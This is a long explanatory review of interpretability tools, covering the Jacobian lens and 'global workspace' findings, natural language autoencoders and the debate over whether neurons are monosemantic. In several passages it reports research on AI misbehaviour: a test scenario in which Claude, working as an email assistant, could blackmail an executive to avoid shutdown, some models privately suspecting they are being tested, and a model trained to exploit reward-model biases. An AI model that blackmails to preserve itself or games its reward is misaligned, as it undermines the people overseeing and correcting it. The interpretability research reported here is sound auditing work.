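In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Later work suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible. *R-lens* changes only the backward pass, which computes the Jacobians. The model's activations stay the same, but the early readouts contain fewer irrelevant tokens and sometimes include relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses.

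The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, changes how Jacobians are averaged. The original lens gives every position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

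A researcher who listed a model's concepts with the July lens could therefore get a different list in October from the same activations. The new list is probably better, but it depends on more decisions, such as which tokens count as spurious.

### From a lens to a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens's direction for each token a J-lens vector. They introduced the term J-space for the set of all activations that one can build by adding up k of these vectors with non-negative weights. The definition needs a limit on k because there are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of enough vectors could match almost any activation. The researchers call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it at 25 or below. Beyond about 25 vectors, adding another typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction.

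The J-space thus depends on the lens, the tokens and k. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as an approximation to what they call a global workspace, which exists in the model regardless of the lens. The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. People can report such information, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without it.

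The researchers looked for representations with the first of these properties and then tested for the others. Finding the first was almost guaranteed, since they had built the lens from effects on what the model says. The other tests could have failed. (They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.)

Many of the tests swap two concepts. If an activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors are 3 and 0.5, the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. After a swap from "spider" to "ant", the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

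Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the animal swaps worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another possibility is that any direction for a concept would work as well as a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They repeated the swaps with each part:

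| Test | J-lens vectors | Part in the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the five likeliest answers when the model names, say, a sport | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| New answer to a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The parts in the J-space made up only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. The remainder still had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from altering the J-space in other layers, and its success rate fell to zero in the first test and 6% in the second. This is the best evidence that the J-space is more than a convenient set of labels.

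The results on flexible use were weaker. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them there along directions that don't match the tokens. While both explanations remain possible, a failed swap is only weak evidence against the theory.

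A token in the readout doesn't show that the model is using the concept for its current task. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so only the swap revealed the difference.

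In the broadest test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. Anthropic's summary overstates this procedure by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The researchers did not remove vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, and if a J-space had 25 active vectors, removing ten would leave more than half of them in place.

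*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the J-space picks out something significant in the model, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. It says that global workspace theory made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations found after seeing the results.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, are more comfortable with the name. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark but point out two differences. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace consists of particular neurons with long connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Loops between brain areas also keep information in the brain's workspace active, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass.

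They also noted that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They suspected that the lens inflated the number, because several tokens can describe one idea. A later experiment with word lists supported this suspicion. After the model had read only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of them were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. The figure of 25 is therefore a count of tokens, and it might well change if the lens used a different vocabulary.

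Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model mixtures of two countries' token vectors. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was nearly always close to the activation for one country or the other. They measured this without the lens, and the change came at about the depth where the lens starts to give readable output. The commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, and those discussions led to better tests but made the commentary a less independent verdict on the name.

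### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with a fixed list of words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's vector in a prompt and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

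‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

where z is the text that the verbalizer wrote for h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. As with an SAE, no labels are necessary, but the information has to pass through a text instead of a sparse list of numbers.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. So the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list the features a language model would use to predict the next part of a text. After this step, the models explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and training on reconstruction raised the figure to 60–80%. The text kept the format of the summaries throughout. Fraser-Taliente and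 colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude were leading and introduced unknown biases. An NLA's vocabulary therefore starts from Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a language model.

With training, NLAs for three Claude models improved on five tests of whether their texts contained information that the activation should encode, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original input would probably score well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the input.

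The two models could also have developed a private code that hid information in the exact wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning a reader would see.

Editing the text can change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit could simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one, and the researchers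 changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activation. This is better evidence that the text described something the model used, because the edit changed the reward and not the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through the public version of the model.

### Findings and false claims

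Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's texts had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect that some training examples had a translated English prompt but an untranslated response, and they later found such examples. Researchers would probably not have trained a probe for "the user is secretly a Russian speaker", but the NLA's texts gave them a hypothesis they could then confirm in another way.

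They also looked for signs that the model suspects a test without saying so. For each conversation, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and checked whether the NLA's text for any of them mentioned an evaluation. It did in 4% of conversations from ordinary coding work, and in more than 5% of conversations for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. The rate fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic. They warn that the rate doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test, partly because checking more tokens would raise the rate.

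Many details in the texts are false. For an activation from a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference wasn't reliable enough to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

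These checks work only for claims about the input. They can't show whether the model suspects it is being tested. A claim can also be true of the input but describe something the activation doesn't encode. Suppose an activation encodes "France" and "capital" but not "Paris". A verbalizer could infer and write "Paris", and the reconstructor could recover both original concepts from that word. The training objective would reward this text even though it names something the activation didn't contain.

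### Tokens, latents and sentences

The Jacobian lens, SAEs and NLAs can all describe an activation without a researcher specifying a concept first, but they produce different vocabularies:

| | Jacobian lens | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked tokens | Active latents | Short paragraphs |
| Source of the words | The model's token vocabulary | Descriptions that people or language models write for the latents | A language model that first learned from Claude's summaries |
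| Typical gaps | Concepts without a token of their own | Concepts without a latent | Anything the verbalizer can't put into words |
| Typical errors | Unreadable or spurious tokens | Misleading descriptions | Invented details and inferences |
| Cost of one readout | One matrix multiplication | One pass through a small network | About 500 tokens of generated text |

This difference affects what a researcher can conclude. Both Anthropic teams used a scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. For Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. For Opus 4.6, an NLA produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which specifies what is fake and who is being manipulated. The reader has to infer these connections from the lens output, whereas the NLA's verbalizer supplies them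 and may get them wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens's words by removing the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related tokens. Sonnet 4.5 then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. This shows the vectors affect the behaviour. But removing them also makes the model less likely to write such words in its visible reasoning, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of an unwritten suspicion from that of a written one.

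Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an NLA with an SAE on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. AI agents had to find out why this version behaved oddly. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them. The NLA's texts described the habits as known biases of reward models, and agents using the NLA could find the cause without access to the training data.

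Some of this advantage may come from what the verbalizer had already learned. It started as a copy of the altered model, which had learned from documents about a fictional research paper on these biases. The data used to train the SAE and the NLA did not include those documents. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the mention of reward models depended on the activations and not just on the verbalizer's earlier training.

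Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens is a compromise between a lens and an NLA. A language model proposes ten short phrases, a second model converts each into a vector, and the lens rebuilds the activation using only a weighted sum of these vectors. In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "expose his affair and". The researchers expect fewer invented claims than from an NLA, because the second model stays fixed while the first one learns and so can't adapt to them. Using only a weighted sum also limits how much of an activation the phrases can cover. On Haiku 4.5 they explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that prevents comparison with the NLA's figures.

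## What happens to old feature names when tools improve?

Researchers have changed their minds twice about whether to name individual neurons. In 2020 they named neurons after what the neurons seemed to detect. By 2023 many had stopped because too many neurons responded to unrelated things, and in 2026 several groups started again. Some of the disputed neurons belong to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its weights haven't changed, so any new names for those neurons must come from changes in researchers' tools and standards.

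### Cats, cars and dogs

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They relied heavily on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image to make a neuron as active as possible. They also looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most. They tested some neurons much more thoroughly. To check the name "curve detector", they drew artificial curves, rotated photographs, traced the weights into and out of the neurons, and hand-wrote replacement weights that behaved much like the originals.

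Neuron 4e:55 was harder to name, because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common, but the visualisations contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic. They didn't apply the term to a neuron that responded to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, because both are dog heads. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic thus depends on a judgement about which inputs are related.

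Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could connect any of 25 pairs of meanings.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to disappear. A neuron in one layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer seemed to have no neuron just for cars, and the first neuron's signal went to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can recover which of the two was present, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

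*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next word in four equally common kinds of text, each with its own next word. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the network gets that word right and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although the network has no overlapping directions.

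### The move to dictionaries

Neurons in language models looked even less promising. In a one-layer model with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a human rater scored neurons out of 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, the OpenAI project that introduced automated descriptions found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, later cited both figures in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

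Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained SAEs on neuron activations. Other researchers returned to image classifiers to look for better units than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) divided a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding a separate circuit for each of its meanings.

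The view that neurons are polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context, was still common in the summer of 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this premise.

### Smaller circuits from the same neurons

One argument for SAEs was that a circuit needs fewer latents than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference came from how researchers had made the comparison.

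Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. The score, called faithfulness, is

(circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

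where each term is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4.6 and "nothing" 1, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same formula should give 0.

Their first change was to measure the neurons' activations directly. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole perceptron, which is those activations multiplied by a matrix. This output goes into the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary. A single active neuron can change nearly all of the 4,096 numbers in the output, so a researcher who counts those numbers may find thousands of units when only one neuron is active. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

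The second change was to the ranking. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's contribution from a slope, which measures how much the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves the activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to that on the original and averages the slopes. This is slow, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which computes one slope in a simplified copy of the model whose nonlinear parts stay fixed at their values for the current input.

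SiLU, Llama's nonlinear function, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary slope at this point, 1.09, gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP instead keeps the factor fixed at 0.88, so the result equals the output. Integrated gradients would also reach 1.76 with enough steps. RelP has a separate rule for products. If the model multiplies 2 by 3, multiplying each number by its slope would credit each with the full 6, so RelP halves both credits to make them add up to 6.

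With both changes, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores. Neuron circuits were then as small and faithful as SAE circuits. RelP helped SAEs much less than it helped neurons, so integrated gradients had put neurons at a disadvantage.

The result is convincing because the researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuits on the original model, so a bad ranking would have led to a bad score. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can name. A second experiment, more relevant to names, used questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons carried out particular steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

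### A second look at the cat and the car

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, which argues that he and his colleagues misread both founding examples in *Zoom In*. 高 (2026) describes the new experiments in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone.

Part of the problem was feature visualisation. InceptionV1 was trained on a dataset with a huge number of cats and dogs, so it has many strong features for them. A program that maximises a neuron's activation can raise it slightly by adding whiskers or fur, which a researcher may then mistake for what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team made the program follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked for what suppressed it.

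With these methods, 4e:55 appears to detect V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activate it, as do cat faces and the fronts of cars. Round faces, balls and wheels push it in the opposite direction.

The new name is better supported than "cats and cars" because it covers flames and fireboats, which nobody would have predicted from the old name. But it also has to explain the cat legs on the original list, and many objects have something like a V in their outline. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with synthetic images, and a researcher could test this neuron the same way by drawing plain Vs and circles, without fur or paint, and varying the angle. The round shapes are weaker evidence about what the network uses, since neurons in InceptionV1 replace negative values with zero before passing them on.

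Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the car circuit and disable parts of it, and concluded that its supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Signals from cars pass through them to later circuits for cars, and signals from dogs to later circuits for dogs. The old name probably came from the visualisations, which turned into dogs because so much of the network is devoted to dogs. If the network had stored its car feature across dog neurons, something in a later layer should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata reports that nothing does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

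His team also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons by shrinking an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to 高, each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader meaning. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage, they should have mixed unrelated things instead. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

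This is only moderate evidence against superposition. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare, and most photographs contain curves. A curve at one particular angle and position is rarer, but superposition still seems less likely in an early layer than in a late one, where the features might be dog breeds.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's best-known figure is about a language model. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

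activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU never goes far below zero, but "up" can be strongly positive or strongly negative. So when the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Cammarata calls the two sides poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

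Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes neurons look less polysemantic. A neuron that responds to rivers at one pole and tax law at the other is polysemantic, but it counts as two poles that each respond to one concept. Even without such neurons, if 90% of poles responded to one concept and the rest were scattered at random, both poles would respond to one concept in only 81% of neurons.

The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher who counts the weaker activations will find more meanings, though Cammarata says these usually turn out to be related. The threshold can be a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one, and he is reluctant to apply one rule to every neuron. Counting only strong activations,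 he estimates from small samples that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures.

Some apparent second functions were artifacts of the labelling tool. It used only the text before each token, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often becomes active when the next word is "boat". Cammarata kept the 90% figure mainly because early readers wanted a rough number, and he warns against treating it as precise.

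He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things similar to those it already detects, then to things similar to those. One neuron first responded to the sound "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sound. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

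A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so this explanation needs a test it could fail. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and check the order in which the neuron's responses appeared. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would be wrong. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. Any count of nameable neurons also needs a comparison with random directions, since annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns in 82% of the random directions.

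The essay drew criticism within days. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is understood. Hilton's estimate and the 90% figure could both be right, because naming each pole doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

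### Predicting when a neuron is active

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, provides stronger evidence for the claim. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Layers in this kind of model contain many small perceptrons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that people can ignore most weak activations when they name and describe features. But the damage could still be concentrated in a few tokens, since the average loss would rise by the same amount if the loss doubled on 2.9% of tokens of typical difficulty and stayed the same on the rest.

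inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this result comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always active. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The same critic tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, while a researcher who wants to explain a single token has twenty times as many neurons to describe.

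The router may also explain part of the apparent cleanness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. The critic plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

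To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons caused each of its strong activations and which later neurons used them. They then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado", perhaps because both words end in "ado".

*PURE* also divided neurons by their circuits, but it treated the parts as separate features. Tigges and colleagues keep the neuron as the unit and list its modes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what a researcher counts as one concept. Listing modes doesn't settle that question, because two unrelated subjects could share a circuit and count as one mode, and one subject could reach a neuron by two routes and count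 as two.

Their last tests concern the descriptions, which AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons:

- A judge with only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
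- Agents could write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, because random text rarely resembles a neuron's subject. The second is harder, because the simulation has to predict the activation strength at each token and the result has to help the model. The third rules out descriptions that merely summarise examples the agents had already seen. All three mainly concern strong activations, so they support names for what a neuron does at its peak more than names for what it does across the rest of its range.

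### One neuron for two Johns

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons more by what they add to the model's output than by what activates them. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt asks about a password-cracking program and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

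This neuron is polysemantic by the standard of 2020, since computer security and the Bible have little in common. The existing automated description is based on the texts that activate the neuron and doesn't mention "John". The neuron has one meaning by Shone and Dunlap's standard.

Researchers have used the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read a neuron's output as words. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

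This consistency is partly built in, because a neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector. Experiments were needed to show whether that vector stands for one recognisable thing, and the 1% figure is evidence that it usually does. Later layers can still use the same vector differently in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues found that removing an SAE latent, which also has a fixed vector, rarely changed the output in one consistent direction.

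The word "John" can refer to more than one person. For the latent that was active on both "coffee" and "coffin", the shared letters were a sign that the name was wrong, whereas this neuron is named after a shared word. Both conclusions are reasonable, because "John" describes what this neuron does better than either subject would, but a reader who sees "monosemantic" in both places could expect something closer to a concept than a string of letters.

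The output names are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen with the help of such names detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### Tools, models or standards

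The figures from 2023 and 2026 look like measurements of the same thing, but almost everything about them differs:

| Year | Model | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | A rater's understanding of each neuron | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| 2023 | GPT-2 | Automated descriptions of whole neurons | About 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Main job of each pole | About 90% with one |
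| 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Modes of each neuron | Most with one, or one dominant |

Better tools account for some of the change. The clearest case comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared the old and new methods on the same model, task and score. Neuron 4e:55 also got a new name while its network stayed the same, although that name also depends on accepting "V shape" as one thing.

Differences between models also account for some of the improvement. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still hard to interpret, even with the new tools. He then changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same. In the last layer, where early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% were now easy to interpret. Size alone can't explain the improvement, because versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly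 readable. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, more completely and more understandably than neurons did. The early conclusion may therefore hold for older image classifiers, and this result doesn't contradict the newer conclusion about modern networks.

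The third cause, a different standard for "one concept", is the hardest to measure. Researchers now treat related meanings as one concept, count poles separately, focus on strong activations and sometimes name a neuron after its output. Each choice has a good reason, and each raises the share of neurons that pass. For language models, the published figures don't show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from each cause. Researchers could separate the causes by reassessing the 2023 one-layer model with current tools, once under the old rubric and once under the new standards.

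Even if most neurons are clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. She thinks that among the neurons, the extra interference would outweigh the benefit of compression. This would explain why Arora and colleagues could find small circuits among neurons but not among the numbers that perceptrons write to the residual stream.

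### Split, merged, replaced or moved

When researchers revise a feature's name, they usually do one of four things:

| Revision | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Split | One latent for base64 | Latents for its letters, its digits and encoded text |
| Merge | Cats and cars | V shapes |
| Replace | Dogs | Symmetrical objects facing the camera |
| Move | Transcoder features for the steps from a city to its state's capital | Small groups of neurons for the same steps |

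Splitting usually leaves old findings intact, at least as summaries. The broad base64 latent, for example, still responds to base64.

After a merge, the original observations still hold, but researchers should expect different responses to new inputs. For example, neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars whatever it is called, but researchers who rename it from "cats and cars" to "V shapes" would no longer expect it to ignore a picture of a flame.

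Replacing a name has more serious consequences, because other conclusions may depend on the old one. Olah and colleagues inferred superposition from a circuit that spread a car signal across dog neurons. If those neurons never detected dogs in particular, the circuit no longer supports that inference, though other evidence may. Changing the labels in the Othello network from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" had a similar effect, because the argument that the network represents the board nonlinearly depended on the old labels.

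The same name can refer to something different when researchers apply it to another kind of unit. Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had used cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, and found similar steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can reuse the names but not the measurements, because switching off a transcoder feature and switching off a group of neurons are different interventions. They have to measure the effect again before they can attach the old result to the new unit.

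## Do different tools converge on the same features?

Arora and colleagues found similar steps from a city to its state's capital in neurons and in transcoders. If tools usually agreed like this, researchers could be more confident that the features belong to the network rather than to the tool. Nobody has a correct list of a language model's features to check the tools against, but researchers can test them on texts whose concepts they chose, on artificial activations with planted features, and on networks small enough to explain in full.

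### Four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with probes. They used a program to generate about 380,000 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They also linked two properties, for example by making sentences about science more likely to be positive, and tested whether each tool could still distinguish the properties in sentences without this link.

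Each method's score is the average, across properties, of the correlation between a property and the latent whose activation correlated with it most. Probes scored substantially higher than every kind of SAE on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Of the SAEs trained on these sentences, the best were sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because sparse shift autoencoders used the final layer and the other SAEs used a middle one. When the correlation between two properties in the training data rose above 0.5, most methods got worse, including the probes, even though probes are trained with labels.

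Most latents carried information about only one concept, but the information about each concept was spread across many latents. When the researchers trained probes on a limited number of latents, adding more made little difference only once the probes had at least ten. The tools therefore both show that the network distinguishes science from fantasy, but they differ in how many features they identify. A probe gives one direction for "science", while a list of latents could have ten entries for it.

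Mueller and colleagues next tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each property, they chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on the output, set it to five times its highest value in training, and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. Selectivity is the change in the target property divided by the sum of the changes in all properties that belong to other concepts. This table gives the average for each type of SAE, with the best single property in brackets, when the training data had only a weak correlation:

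| SAE type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. Each target has seven to nine properties from other concepts, so each of those properties changes, on average, about half as much as the target. A latent that responds to one concept can thus affect several. But the two experiments didn't necessarily use the same latents. The researchers chose latents for steering by their estimated effects, so those with poor selectivity may not be the ones that best matched a concept.

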